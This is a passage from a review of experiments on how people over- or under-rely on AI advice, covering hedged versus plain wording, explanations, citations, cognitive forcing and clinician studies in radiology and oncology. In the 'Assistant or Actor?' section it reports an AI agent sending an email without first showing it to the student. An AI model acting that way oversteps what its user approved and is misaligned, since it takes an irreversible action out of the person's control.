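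The AI's responses were hedged ("I'm not sure"), assertive ("Undoubtedly") or plain. The plain responses, which the researchers call "medium confidence", were in the model's normal style. On average, people moved 10.6 points towards the AI's position after a hedged response, 13.2 after an assertive one and 15.6 after a plain one. Plain responses also roughly doubled the odds that people would change sides, compared with hedged ones. Assertive responses had no significant effect on those odds.

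Wu and colleagues suggest that overconfident language puts some people off. They compared each tone only with the hedged responses, so it is less certain that plain statements beat assertive ones. But other work is consistent with their suggestion. *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (2025) cites an experiment by Xu and others in which trust was higher when the AI expressed a medium level of uncertainty. Zhou and colleagues left plain statements out of their trivia game because people in their earlier research had rarely overridden such statements. People seem to treat a missing caveat as a sign of confidence, as the doctor did with the tidy scan report in the first example. A developer who removes words like "certainly" from a model's answers may therefore do little to reduce overreliance.

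Detail also made the responses more persuasive. Detailed responses contained at least two citations, two facts and two statistics, while brief ones had one citation, one fact and at most one statistic. People were more likely to change sides after a detailed response, and they moved their sliders further. People with strong initial beliefs were harder to persuade, whatever the style of the response.

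The experiment can't show whether tone or detail leads people into error, because the AI was always right about the factual claims. Participants' accuracy rose from 63% to 80%. Extra detail may also be a good reason to change one's mind when it consists of real evidence. In this experiment, hedging made people slower to give up false beliefs. People who read a hedged response moved away from the AI's position in about 23% of cases, compared with 18% for plain responses.

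### Explanations that persuade in both directions

Researchers long hoped that explanations would help people spot an AI's mistakes, since bad reasoning should be easier to recognise than a bad answer. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) tested this by recruiting 1,626 people on Mechanical Turk for three tasks. In one task people judged whether beer reviews were positive, in another they did the same for book reviews, and in the third they answered logic questions from the US law school admission test.

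Earlier studies had often used an AI much more accurate than the people it advised, so anything that made people agree with it more often would also make them more accurate. Bansal and colleagues chose cases on which the AI and unaided people did about equally well. Everyone who had AI help saw its recommendation and confidence score. Some also saw an explanation, which was highlighted words or sentences for the reviews and a short written argument for the logic questions. One of the researchers had prepared an argument for every possible answer to the logic questions, so even a wrong recommendation came with an argument supporting it.

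AI help improved accuracy on all three tasks, but adding explanations made no significant difference. On the beer reviews, people working alone were right 82% of the time and the AI 84%. People who saw the AI's recommendation and confidence reached 89%, and people who also saw the main explanation reached 88%.

That small difference is the net result of two larger effects. On the beer reviews and logic questions, explaining the recommended answer made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong. People accepted the AI's advice more often but were no better at telling whether it was right. On the book reviews, however, explanations improved accuracy by about 5% when the AI was wrong, possibly because most of its mistakes were obvious and people had learned to be suspicious.

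Bansal and colleagues also tried an explanation that changed with the AI's confidence. Participants always saw the case for the AI's recommendation, but they saw the case for the alternative only when the AI was less confident. On the review tasks, the threshold was about 89% confidence. The AI was right on 24 of the 25 reviews above it and 18 of the 25 below it. Participants agreed with the AI less often when it was unsure, but their overall accuracy didn't significantly improve. Again, they may have recognised doubtful advice without being able to do better themselves.

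Explanations can mislead partly because a model can write a readable argument for a conclusion it reached in some other way, and the reader sees only whether the argument sounds convincing. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, a doctoral thesis by Jingyi Sun, calls an explanation faithful if it reflects the model's actual decision process, and warns that unfaithful explanations can give users unjustified confidence.

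### Explanations as a substitute for checking

More recent work suggests people use explanations sensibly when they can easily look at the evidence. In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) asked 208 people to imagine they were about to publish assessments of whether claims were true. For each of eight claims, participants saw an AI's verdict and its certainty as a percentage, and could click to see two documents the AI had used. They then chose between "Use AI prediction" and "Do more research". The AI was right about half the claims.

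One group saw the verdict and percentage without an explanation. Another saw an explanation of the verdict, and the third saw an explanation of what made the AI more or less certain, such as a conflict between the documents.

| | Used the AI's verdict when it was right | Used it when it was wrong | Opened every document |
|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 73% | 36% | 83% |
| Explanation of the verdict | 76% | 39% | 57% |
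| Explanation of the uncertainty | 71% | 32% | 55% |

Neither explanation significantly changed how often people used the AI's verdict. People's sensitivity to whether the verdict was right was about 1.0 in all three groups. They used the verdict 63% of the time when the AI's certainty was above 50%, and 47% of the time when it was below.

Far fewer people opened every document when they had an explanation to read. This does not seem to have hurt them in this experiment, perhaps because the explanation or a single document usually gave them enough information. Some said they caught the AI's mistakes by noticing that its explanation didn't fit the evidence. That would be harder if the evidence against the explanation were only in the document they hadn't opened, and eight claims are too few to show how often this would happen.

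The experiment also made checking unusually easy. The documents were one click away, and participants had up to five minutes per claim with little else to do. In an early version of the task, which asked only whether the claim was true, people concentrated on the documents and largely ignored the AI. A doctor who has other patients waiting and must open another program to see the original scan may be more tempted to read only the explanation.

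Sun's thesis reprints this experiment, so the finding mentioned earlier, that people were slightly more confident when the AI was more certain, comes from the same 208 participants and isn't separate evidence.

### Citations and professional appearance

Citations can make an answer look well supported even if nobody reads them. In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025) had 303 people ask a chatbot ten questions of their own and rate their trust in each reply from 1 to 10. ChatGPT wrote the replies, which were at most three sentences long. Some people saw no citations, some saw one and some saw five. The chatbot hadn't used any of the cited sources. The researchers found them by running each finished reply through a web search, and some participants instead saw citations taken from other people's questions.

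People trusted replies more when the replies had citations, even randomly chosen ones, although relevant citations raised trust more. Five citations raised trust no more than one did. People checked the citations on fewer than 10% of the replies that had them. Those who did check gave lower ratings, either because checking exposed a problem or because they were already suspicious.

This is fairly clean evidence that the appearance of support raises trust. It doesn't show that people would act differently, because participants only gave ratings and made no decisions. The experiment also didn't compare right and wrong answers.

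*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) did make that comparison and found that sources reduced people's reliance on wrong answers and increased it on right ones. Useless sources or broken links presumably wouldn't have this benefit, according to the paper. People may benefit from sources without reading them, since the name of a reliable website is itself informative. In one question-answering experiment that Warren and colleagues describe, people opened a source only 22–28% of the time, but overreliance was still lower when sources were listed. The researchers who ran that experiment had chosen accurate sources.

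When Warren and colleagues hid the names of the sources, participants looked for other signs of quality. Some considered the documents' format and language, and especially statistics. One participant usually sided with the AI if the evidence contained "actual numbers", even though they could not tell where the numbers came from.

Few experiments vary only the professional layout of an answer. The closest evidence is on length, detail and citations, which all tend to make an answer more convincing. None of the experiments described here compared the same AI answer as ordinary text and as a formatted report with headings and an "Impression" line, so it is only a guess that a standard report layout would make a doctor more willing to operate. It could even make an expert less willing, because experts know what a good report contains and may notice sooner that something is missing.

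## Experiments in which people can decline to answer, check or delay

In most of the experiments described so far, people had to give an answer, but a surgeon, lender or commander can usually say they don't know, check further or delay the decision. Taking an irreversible action rules out those options, so an experiment that offers them is closer to a real choice about whether to operate or fire a weapon.

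### Saying "I don't know"

*AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports five experiments with 3,132 people in total. Participants answered six questions about small visual details in films, such as which vehicle a character drives in an Italian comedy. They could always write "I don't know" or leave the answer blank. Some had no AI, while others could ask the AI model Step 3.5 Flash or, in the last experiment, saw its answer automatically.

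The researchers wanted the AI to be wrong, so they chose details that rarely appear in online text. After the first experiment, they stopped querying the model live and showed people one of three answers it had already given to each question. Only two of those 18 stored answers contained something the researchers would have marked as correct (a green turtle and a white football kit).

In experiments 2 to 4, half the participants earned 10 cents for a right answer, lost 10 cents for a wrong one and got nothing for declining.

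| Experiment | Declined, no AI | Declined, with AI | Correct, no AI | Correct, with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1a | 36% | 6% | – | – |
| 1b | 44% | 3% | – | – |
| 2, no money at stake | 17% | 1% | 28% | 10% |
| 2, money at stake | 21% | 2% | 33% | 17% |
| 3, no money at stake | 32% | 2% | 28% | 11% |
| 3, money at stake | 41% | 8% | 27% | 16% |
| 4, no money at stake | 35% | 1% | 27% | 7% |
| 4, money at stake | 39% | 7% | 27% | 14% |

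People with AI advice almost never declined to answer, whether they asked for the advice or were simply shown it. With no money at stake, they answered more questions than people without AI but got only about a third as many right, so they must have given up some answers they would have got right alone. They did no better than the roughly 11% they would have scored by copying the AI's stored answers every time. They were also much more confident in experiment 2, the only one that measured confidence. With no money at stake, average confidence was 76 out of 100 with AI and 30 without. With money at stake, it was 74 with AI and 38 without.

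Financial incentives helped a little. They led people to ask for the AI's advice less often, and those with AI got 5 to 7 percentage points more answers right, but the share of questions they declined rose by 6 points at most. Judging by the averages in experiment 3, people with AI lost about 6 cents per question, compared with about half a cent for people without it.

A change in belief could explain why people with AI stopped declining to answer. Under this payment rule, a person should answer whenever they are more than 50% sure, and people with AI were 74% sure on average. Marcoccia and colleagues suggest that a smoothly worded AI answer also lowers people's decision threshold, which is how sure of what they know they need to feel before replying. To show this, the researchers would have to compare people who were equally confident with and without AI. Where no money was at stake, answering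 carried no penalty, and the AI gave even uninterested participants something to type.

Because the advice was wrong, it clearly did harm when participants declined to answer less often. If an AI is usually right, following it is often better than saying "I don't know", so declining less often needn't be a problem. The participants didn't know that the advice was wrong, and they had some reason to trust it. When the researchers put the questions to GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, all three failed on the hardest one but were often right on the others.

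The experiments show what people do when an AI is wrong and its answer contains no sign of the error. They can't show whether access to AI leaves people better or worse off overall, or whether people would decline as rarely if the AI were usually right. They also can't isolate the effect of the AI's confidence, because the researchers never varied it. Everyone with AI saw plain statements without a confidence score, and the researchers compared them with people who had no AI.

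### When a warning replaces a check

Showing an AI's uncertainty can change how much people check before they answer. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* reports an experiment in which 192 people answered eight hard medical questions with help from GPT-4o mini, which was right on four of them. Participants could click on links in the AI's answer or search the web in a panel beside it. One group saw no sign of uncertainty, another saw a single score for the whole answer, and a third saw the less probable words shaded red. The fourth group saw a diagram that split the answer into a main claim and the arguments for and against it, each with its own score.

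Shading words red raised agreement with the AI from 67% to 73%, without making people check more. The increase was similar for right and wrong answers. The researchers think that cues on single words reassure people about the answer as a whole. This is plausible, since a paragraph with three red words also has dozens of unmarked ones, which readers may assume are reliable.

Agreement stayed at 67% with the diagram, but people checked less. They clicked a link for 32% of questions, compared with 56% for people who saw no uncertainty, and searched the web for 25% instead of 34%. They were also less confident in their final answers.

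The researchers suggest that people treated the diagram as a check in itself. Suppose an AI reports a lung tumour and gives separate scores for the spot's ragged edge, its growth since the last scan and the lack of any past infection. A surgeon who reads and compares these scores may feel that they have examined the evidence. But the scores come from the same model as the diagnosis. If the model has missed an old infection in the patient's notes, both the diagnosis and the scores can be wrong, and only the notes or a biopsy would reveal the mistake.

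This explanation fits the results, but the experiment didn't test it directly. The diagram differed from the other displays in its layout and in how finely it divided the uncertainty, and it also listed arguments against the AI's answer. One participant skipped checking because the AI seemed to have summarised "all key information", which suggests that the summary mattered as much as the scores. People who saw the diagram also searched less when the AI was right than when it was wrong, so they hadn't cut back on checking indiscriminately. They were almost as accurate as people who saw no uncertainty (65% and 66%), perhaps because the questions were so hard that searching didn't help much.

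A warning can also prompt people to check an answer. *Comparing Traditional and LLM-based Search for Consumer Choice* (2023) describes an experiment in which GPT-3, a much older model, gave an implausibly small cargo space for a large car. People rarely questioned the figure when it appeared in ordinary text, but were more likely to ask a follow-up question when colour marked it as uncertain. The colour pointed to one number that was easy to ask about, whereas a diagram of scored arguments gives the reader much more to study before they look anywhere else.

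### Checking less while trusting the AI too little

In *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025), people checked less when the AI was confident but still gave its predictions too little weight, so checking less does not necessarily mean relying on the AI too much. Two of these economists also worked on the chest X-ray study described earlier. In this experiment, 1,501 members of the public each judged whether 30 statements based on Wikipedia were true. They saw a calibrated probability from GPT-4o, could search the web, and earned 35 cents for each statement they classified correctly.

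People were right 73.5% of the time and the AI alone 73.3%, but they did well on different statements. When the AI gave a statement a 50% chance of being true, people were right 62% of the time. When it gave a chance below 33% or above 69%, people would have done better by following it.

People also spent about 40% less time on statements the AI rated as certainly true than on those it rated at 50%. Part of that difference could be because the AI is surest about easy statements. To account for this, a second stage with 2,000 people compared statements for which people saw the AI's probability with statements for which they didn't. When the probability was above 75%, showing it reduced the time people took by 7 seconds (the average across all statements was roughly 48 seconds) and reduced clicks on the search link by 8 percentage points. When the probability was between 25% and 75%, showing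 it reduced time by 1 second and clicks by 2 percentage points.

Both findings can hold because people decide how hard to look separately from how much weight to give what they find. Suppose half of all statements are true, and the AI gives one of them a 90% chance of being true. Reassured, the reader only glances at a search page, which on its own would suggest a 20% chance. If the two pieces of evidence are independent, combining them correctly gives 69%, so the reader should still answer "true". But Agarwal and colleagues estimate that people gave their own evidence a weight of 1.6 and the AI's a weight of 0.8, where 1 is correct. With those weights, the combined estimate is 39%, so the reader rejects good advice because of a brief look at the search page.

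The participants' main problem was overconfidence in their own evidence. The researchers estimate that correcting it would raise accuracy by 1.7 percentage points, while correcting the weight they gave the AI's evidence would add only 0.1. The radiologists in the X-ray study, by contrast, gave their own reading roughly the right weight and the AI's far too little.

The lost effort did little harm in this experiment. It slightly weakened people's own evidence on statements the AI rated as probably false, and made almost no difference on the others. But the AI was well calibrated, and participants learned the right answer after every statement. A surgeon might be using an overconfident AI and might not learn the right answer after each decision.

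Checking less can also be a sensible response to good advice, even if it leads to more mistakes. *Does AI Help or Harm?* (2026) presents a theory in which advice that arrives before a person does their own costly research can make the final choice worse. In the surgical example, if the surgeon skips the biopsy because of a calibrated score of 0.98, this saves 1 unit but causes an average loss of 0.8 units from needless operations. More patients lose part of a lung unnecessarily, although the saving is slightly larger than the loss.

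In the most accurate arrangement that Agarwal and colleagues tested, the AI decided alone when its probability was below 33% or above 69%, and people decided the rest. This arrangement was right 74.9% of the time, compared with 72.3% when people decided every case and could see the AI's probability. The rule treats all mistakes as equally serious, so it would be a poor guide for the surgeon, who needs to be 97.5% sure before operating without a biopsy.

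### Asking for a pause or a first answer

Designers have tried to protect people's judgement by slowing them down. An interface can delay or withhold the AI's advice, or ask for the user's answer first. Researchers call this cognitive forcing, and Zana Buçinca and colleagues reported in 2021 that these measures can reduce over-reliance on AI.

Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024), in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, compared three ways of making people think harder about advice from GPT-4o. Their 400 participants each answered two logic questions from the US law school admission test and estimated the number of beans in two jars, first alone and then with advice. The researchers made the advice on the logic questions wrong half the time. One group saw the advice unchanged, a second also saw a reminder to verify it, and a third saw its less probable words highlighted. The fourth saw the reasoning without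 the final answer, so they had to work out what GPT-4o recommended.

The first two columns of figures below show how people responded after disagreeing with the AI on a logic question. The last two apply those rates to 100 hypothetical disagreements, to show how many good decisions people would make if the AI's advice were worth following in 50 or 80 of them.

| | Followed helpful advice | Rejected unhelpful advice | Good decisions if 50 of 100 are helpful | Good decisions if 80 of 100 are helpful |
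|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged advice | 66% | 44% | 55 | 62 |
| Reminder to verify | 71% | 56% | 64 | 68 |
| Highlighted words | 52% | 62% | 57 | 54 |
| No final answer | 58% | 63% | 61 | 59 |

Highlighting words and removing the final answer both helped people reject bad advice, but also seemed to make them follow good advice less often. With an AI that is usually helpful, that loss would outweigh the gain. The drops in following good advice could be due to chance, because each person answered only two logic questions. The drop was clearer in the bean task. When the AI left out its final figure, the share of people who moved from their own bad estimate towards a better one fell from 91% to 67%, while the share who resisted a worse estimate rose from 15% to 43%.

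The plain reminder did surprisingly well, giving the best results on the logic questions even though its wording never changed. It made no significant difference to how well people told good advice from bad in the bean task, and Bo and colleagues warn that users may learn to ignore it. On the logic questions, people also gained more confidence, on average, after making the wrong decision about whether to follow the AI than after making the right one. A doctor who pauses to reconsider may therefore become more confident in a mistaken decision.

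Everyone in this experiment, including the people who saw unchanged advice, first answered alone. The comparison therefore can't show whether answering alone first helps, although the researchers think it may make people more careful. A pause also differs from a delay in which people learn something, which is what makes waiting useful. Someone who spends another minute rereading the same advice may learn nothing.

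### Raising the stakes or removing the chance to undo

In *Raising the Stakes*, Johnson (2025) looked at whether people use extra time well when more depends on the answer. Fifty-two people diagnosed an invented bone disease in 40 pictures of block-shaped creatures, first alone and then with an AI that was right on 28 of them. For one group, the disease was mild, treatment carried little risk and the promised bonus was £1.50. For the other, the disease was life-threatening, treatment was invasive and the promised bonus was £4.50.

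The high-stakes group took longer over each picture after getting the AI's advice, but accepted more of its mistakes. In the low-stakes group, but not the high-stakes group, people who took longer were more likely to stick to a correct answer when the AI disagreed. Johnson suggests that people under pressure may hand over responsibility to the AI when they can't confirm their own judgement.

This evidence is weak because the groups were small and people in both rated the task as equally important, so the higher stakes may not have felt much higher. The high-stakes group also needed 90% accuracy to keep the full bonus, compared with 75% for the other group, which made the task harder as well as more serious. The three film experiments that varied payment, with about 2,500 people in total, suggest the opposite. Money made participants seek the AI's advice less and reject more of its errors.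 Those participants could decline to answer, while participants in Johnson's study had to choose a diagnosis.

Neither study varied whether people could undo a mistake. *Assistant or Actor?* (2026) comes closer. It examined how 20 students reacted to an AI agent, which carries out tasks as well as giving advice. In a moderately important task, the agent sent an email without showing it to the student first. In a more important task, it chose a file, which the student could check before using. Students trusted the agent significantly less after the email and wanted more say over what it did. All 20 complained that it had sent the email without asking, and 18 wanted a preview.

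The researchers conclude that irreversibility caused the loss of trust. But the email also went to another person, while the file stayed with the student, so embarrassment could explain some of the reaction. The students' answers fit Huffman's finding that people think irreversible decisions deserve more care. However, the students were judging something the agent had already done, so their answers don't show that a student would have read the preview closely, or held the email back if the agent had seemed sure of it.

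None of these experiments varied both the AI's stated confidence and whether people could undo the result. Adapting one of them to do so would be fairly simple. In the film quiz, for example, researchers could vary the AI's stated confidence, let half the participants change an answer for a small fee after seeing more evidence, and make the other half's answers final.

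## Experiments with clinicians

Doctors might handle AI advice differently from the public, who took part in most of the experiments so far, because doctors are accountable for their mistakes and know far more about medicine than the lay people who answered Kim and colleagues' medical questions. Researchers have mostly tested how AI affects doctors' diagnoses. Fewer have asked what the doctor would do next, which matters more for irreversible action because a doctor can correct a wrong diagnosis until someone acts on it.

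### Wrong advice and diagnosis

*Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023) tested 27 radiologists on 50 mammograms. They rated each one on BI-RADS, a standard scale for how suspicious a breast scan looks, and saw a suggested rating that supposedly came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system. Twelve of the next 40 were wrong.

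| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the most experienced radiologists got fewer than half the ratings right when the suggestion was wrong. The least experienced were also the most likely to follow a suggestion that overstated how suspicious a scan was, which can lead to a needless biopsy.

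The researchers didn't compare these results with radiologists working without AI, as the trade magazine Diagnostic Imaging notes, so it is hard to say how much harm the wrong suggestions did. If the inexperienced radiologists would have rated 60% of the scans correctly on their own, wrong suggestions would have lowered their accuracy by about 40 percentage points and right ones would have raised it by about 20. The AI would then have had to be right more than two-thirds of the time to improve their accuracy overall.

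Another mammography experiment tracked where readers looked. When the AI wrongly suggested there was no cancer, the median share of cancers that readers caught fell from 71% to 39%, according to AuntMinnie's news report *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*. Readers also looked at the cancers less often and for less time. This is some of the most direct evidence that AI reassurance reduces checking, and it fits Skitka's conclusion that students in the flying task hadn't looked at their gauges.

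Training in how to use AI doesn't seem to prevent the problem. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 randomized trial with 44 physicians in Pakistan who had all taken a 20-hour course that covered how to evaluate AI output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. Half the physicians got the recommendations unchanged. For the other half, the researchers had inserted errors into the recommendations for three of the six cases.

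Physicians given unchanged recommendations scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, and those given flawed ones scored 73.3%. The difference was 14 points after adjustment. The first-choice diagnosis was right 90.5% of the time with unchanged recommendations and 76.1% with flawed ones. Only half the cases contained errors, so the drop on those cases was probably about twice the average. The trial had no group without AI, so it doesn't show whether the physicians would have done better with no advice.

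About 70% of the physicians consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician, a digest of medical research. The trial shows the effect of the errors, not the fluency, because both groups read fluent text, although NEJM Clinician presents it as a test of a "fluency trap". Sánchez notes that the studies in his review didn't test whether fluent, assured language sways doctors.

Doctors can also gain too little from good advice. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) gave randomly chosen physicians GPT-4 as well as the usual reference sources. Those physicians scored 76% and the others scored 74%, a difference that could be due to chance. GPT-4 alone scored 92%.

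Dermatologists were even harder to persuade. *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems* describes an experiment in which they gave a diagnosis, saw the AI's advice and could then change their diagnosis. They switched to the right answer in only 139 of the 1,384 cases (10%) where they were wrong and the AI was right, and they kept their answer in 487 of the 569 cases (86%) where they were right and the AI was wrong. The radiologists in the chest X-ray study by Agarwal and colleagues also gave the AI too little weight.

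One possible reason for the difference is that the dermatologists had already committed to an answer before they saw the AI's suggestion, while Dratsch's radiologists saw it as they formed an opinion. The first ten suggestions in Dratsch's experiment were also correct, which would have raised trust. The order of events may therefore matter as much as the profession. A doctor who reads the AI's report before opening the scan is in a similar position to Dratsch's radiologists.

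Experiments that plant errors are also a poor guide to how a good system affects doctors overall. Sánchez describes MASAI, a Swedish trial that randomly assigned about 106,000 women to breast screening with AI support or to the standard reading by two radiologists. Screening found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.0 without. It caught 80.5% of cancers with AI and 73.8% without, and correctly cleared 98.5% of healthy women in both groups. The signal detection measure d′, which reflects how well readers tell cancers from healthy tissue, was about 3.0 with AI and 2.8 without, so readers using AI weren't simply readier to call women back. But the trial didn't measure overdiagnosis, the detection of cancers that would never have caused harm, so some of the extra cancers may not have needed treatment.

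### When the AI states its confidence or explains itself

Dratsch suggested to the Radiological Society of North America that showing the probability of each AI output could reduce automation bias. There is little evidence on whether this works with clinicians.

In *Explainability and AI Confidence in Clinical Decision Support Systems*, Rezaeian, Bayrak and Asan (2025) had 28 clinicians, mostly radiologists, diagnose breast ultrasound images as healthy, benign or malignant. The AI was about 81% accurate. Clinicians first worked alone, then saw the AI's diagnosis, and in later rounds also saw probabilities and a marked tumour location. When the AI's confidence was low, they agreed with it less and took longer. According to the paper's summary, high confidence led to overreliance and less accurate diagnoses, but the paper is inconsistent about whether it also raised trust.

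Clinicians may have spent longer on images with low confidence scores because they treated a low score as a reason to look again and a high score as permission to stop. But Rezaeian and colleagues didn't assign the scores at random, and images on which an AI is unsure are probably harder for people too. That could explain the longer times even if the scores had no effect. Everyone also went through the rounds in the same order, so practice or tiredness could have affected the results.

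*Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine*, a scoping review, found only two studies that tested telling clinicians how certain an AI was. In one, this information generally improved diagnoses, but clinicians did worse when the AI's certainty was high. That closely matches the results of Rezaeian and colleagues, so it may not be separate evidence. In the other, explanations helped experts but not non-experts when the AI's certainty was low. Perhaps only experts could check the reasons given for a doubtful diagnosis.

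Explanations have much the same weakness with clinicians as with the public. *Fool Me Once?* (2024) compared written and visual explanations in a clinical decision-support task and found that explanations improved performance when the AI's advice and its explanation were both right or both wrong. When the AI was wrong but its explanation contained correct information, people were more likely to agree with the AI. For example, an AI might wrongly diagnose cancer but accurately describe the spot's ragged edge, and a doctor who sees that the edge is ragged may feel that they have confirmed the diagnosis.

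In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, radiologists made the most accurate diagnoses when a language model set out its reasoning step by step. But the reasoning may not help much when the answer is wrong. In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, physicians diagnosed rare blood diseases, tried again after seeing a model's answer, and tried a third time after seeing its reasoning. When the model's answer was biased, their second attempts were often no better or even worse than their first, and the reasoning didn't reduce the effect. This happened even though the physicians tended to rate these answers as neutral or negative. The size of the biased answers' effect is very uncertain.

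### Surer but not more accurate

AI can make doctors more confident in their own diagnoses even when it doesn't make the diagnoses better. *Augmenting Clinical Decision-Making with an Interactive and Interpretable AI Copilot* (2026) tested a system with 16 kidney specialists and obstetricians. Their accuracy didn't significantly improve, but their confidence did. The researchers present this as a benefit, because the clinicians could verify the system's reasoning. The extra confidence would also be a risk if it led a doctor to skip a test.

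*Diagnostic accuracy of otitis media with and without a fictitious AI support* reports a similar rise in confidence among primary care physicians and medical students who diagnosed ear infections from images. Their average confidence rose from 3.9 to 4.2 on a six-point scale when they had input from a made-up AI, and it rose at every level of experience. Practice may explain part of the increase, since they took the test with AI second.

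The same thing may have happened in an autism study, *Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence*. Clinicians were right 62.5% of the time when the AI suggested the correct diagnosis and 40.0% of the time when it didn't. They were somewhat more confident with the AI than without it, though the difference fell just short of statistical significance. Their confidence didn't follow the AI's accuracy. None of these three studies recorded treatments.

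### From diagnosis to treatment

Some wrong diagnoses never lead to treatment. *Black Box Warning*, an article on language models in infectious disease medicine, cites a study of automated readings of electrocardiograms, which record the heart's rhythm. When the software wrongly diagnosed atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat, clinicians accepted the diagnosis in a quarter of cases, and in 10% it led to unnecessary drugs to control the rhythm or prevent clots. If both figures refer to the same set of cases, about three in five of the accepted errors didn't lead to those drugs. An experiment that measured only whether clinicians accepted the diagnosis would have overstated the harm.

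In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, Dusunceli Atman, Bozer Uludag and colleagues (2026) asked 20 radiology residents, doctors in specialist training, to read written reports on 15 invented breast-imaging patients. Each report included the line "AI estimated malignancy risk" with a percentage, and a short AI interpretation of the case. The residents gave a BI-RADS score as their diagnosis and chose the next step from annual screening, short-term follow-up, more imaging and a biopsy.

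Each case had two versions. In one, the AI's risk estimate agreed with the opinion of two experienced radiologists. In the other, the estimate was wrong, typically by about 41 percentage points, and so was the interpretation. The residents saw one version of each case, chosen at random. Ten were in their first three years of training, and the other ten were further along and had completed a rotation in breast imaging. The table gives the share of cases in which the residents chose the right next step.

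| Type of case | Early-stage residents, right estimate | Early-stage residents, wrong estimate | Advanced residents, wrong estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malignant | 92% | 48% | 96% |
| Intermediate | 64% | 40% | 80% |
| Benign | 76% | 48% | 92% |
| All | 77% | 45% | 89% |

Advanced residents chose the correct step 91% of the time when the AI's estimates were correct, and incorrect estimates made almost no difference to them. Early-stage residents did much worse with incorrect estimates, whether the AI made a cancer look harmless or a harmless finding look dangerous. The AI therefore moved early-stage residents towards whatever its estimate implied rather than making them more willing to act in general, as one would expect if it had changed their beliefs.

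Missing a cancer is harder to reverse than ordering a needless biopsy. The biopsy usually shows that the finding is harmless before anyone operates, but a missed cancer may become incurable. The more serious danger in this experiment therefore came from low-risk estimates that discouraged further checks.

Among early-stage residents, wrong AI estimates lowered the accuracy of management by 32 percentage points and of BI-RADS scores by 19 across all cases. For malignant cases, residents given right estimates chose the correct BI-RADS group only 44% of the time, but the right next step 92% of the time. With wrong estimates, these figures fell to 16% and 48%. Dusunceli Atman and colleagues conclude that trainees who describe a finding correctly can still let the AI mislead them about what to do.

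That could mean that the AI affected their decision threshold as well as their beliefs, but the experiment can't establish this because the residents didn't state a probability of cancer and the two accuracy scores aren't on the same scale. They also saw the AI's interpretation next to the percentage, so we can't tell how much of the effect came from the percentage. The interpretation may have had its own effect, as the recommendation in Kentucky's bail hearings did. The scoping review mentioned above cites a study in which clinicians agreed with an AI more often when it told them what to do than when it only described the case.

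Early-stage residents partly recognised the wrong estimates. When they rated their confidence in the AI's estimates from 1 to 5, their median rating was 3 for the wrong ones and 4 for the right ones, compared with 1 and 5 among advanced residents. The early-stage residents seem to have had doubts but lacked the knowledge to act on them, much like the people in Steyvers and colleagues' experiment.

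The study is too small to give precise figures. For each type of case, the percentages for early-stage residents are based on about 25 decisions by ten people, so the fall from 92% to 48% means 12 correct decisions instead of 23. No participant worked without AI. The residents also had only written descriptions of patients, whereas a radiologist looking at a real scan can check the AI's number against the scan itself. In most hospitals, a senior doctor would also review a junior resident's decision.

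### Learning from the results of treatment

Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026), in *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, tested whether doctors who treat many patients notice when an AI is wrong. They recruited 105 physicians online. Each saw 60 fictitious patients with an invented disease, decided whether to give each one a new drug, and learned straight away whether the patient had recovered. An AI had labelled half the patients as highly sensitive to the drug and half as having low sensitivity. The labels were uninformative, because in both groups 70% of patients recovered with the drug and 20% without it.

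The physicians gave the drug to 89% of the patients with the "high" label and 56% of those with the "low" label. Of 30 patients with the "low" label, about 13 went untreated, and roughly 6.6 of those did not recover but would have with the drug. Among 30 patients with the "high" label, the equivalent number was 1.6.

After all 60 patients, the physicians still thought the drug worked better for the "high" group. They rated its effectiveness at 69.5 out of 100 for the "high" group and 51 for the "low" group, when the right answer was 50 for both. The labels therefore led them to overrate the drug for the "high" group, but not to underrate it for the "low" group. In a second experiment the drug did nothing for anyone, and the physicians didn't realise that either.

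This may be partly because the physicians' own decisions made the labels look accurate. At the rates above, about 65% of the "high" patients would recover, compared with 48% of the "low" patients, only because more of the "high" patients got the drug. To notice this, a physician would have to compare treated patients in one group with treated patients in the other.

How often the physicians gave the drug was not significantly related to how reliable they thought the AI was. The labels had no confidence scores, so the experiment can't show whether a hedge such as "60% likely to be highly sensitive" would have made the physicians more alert. The physicians also couldn't draw on medical knowledge, because the drug and the disease were invented. But they got faster and cleaner feedback than doctors usually get, which makes their failure to learn from it more worrying.

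### Better forecasts, unchanged decisions

AI can also change what doctors believe without changing what they do. In *The Impact of Machine Learning Mortality Risk Prediction on Clinician Prognostic Accuracy*, Parikh, Ferrell and colleagues (2025) showed 51 US oncologists descriptions of three patients with advanced lung cancer. The oncologists estimated each patient's life expectancy in months. They also said whether they would refer the patient to palliative care, which aims to relieve symptoms and distress, and whether they would discuss advance care planning, meaning what treatment the patient would want near the end of life. They then read the same description with a one-sentence survival forecast from a hypothetical algorithm added, and answered again.

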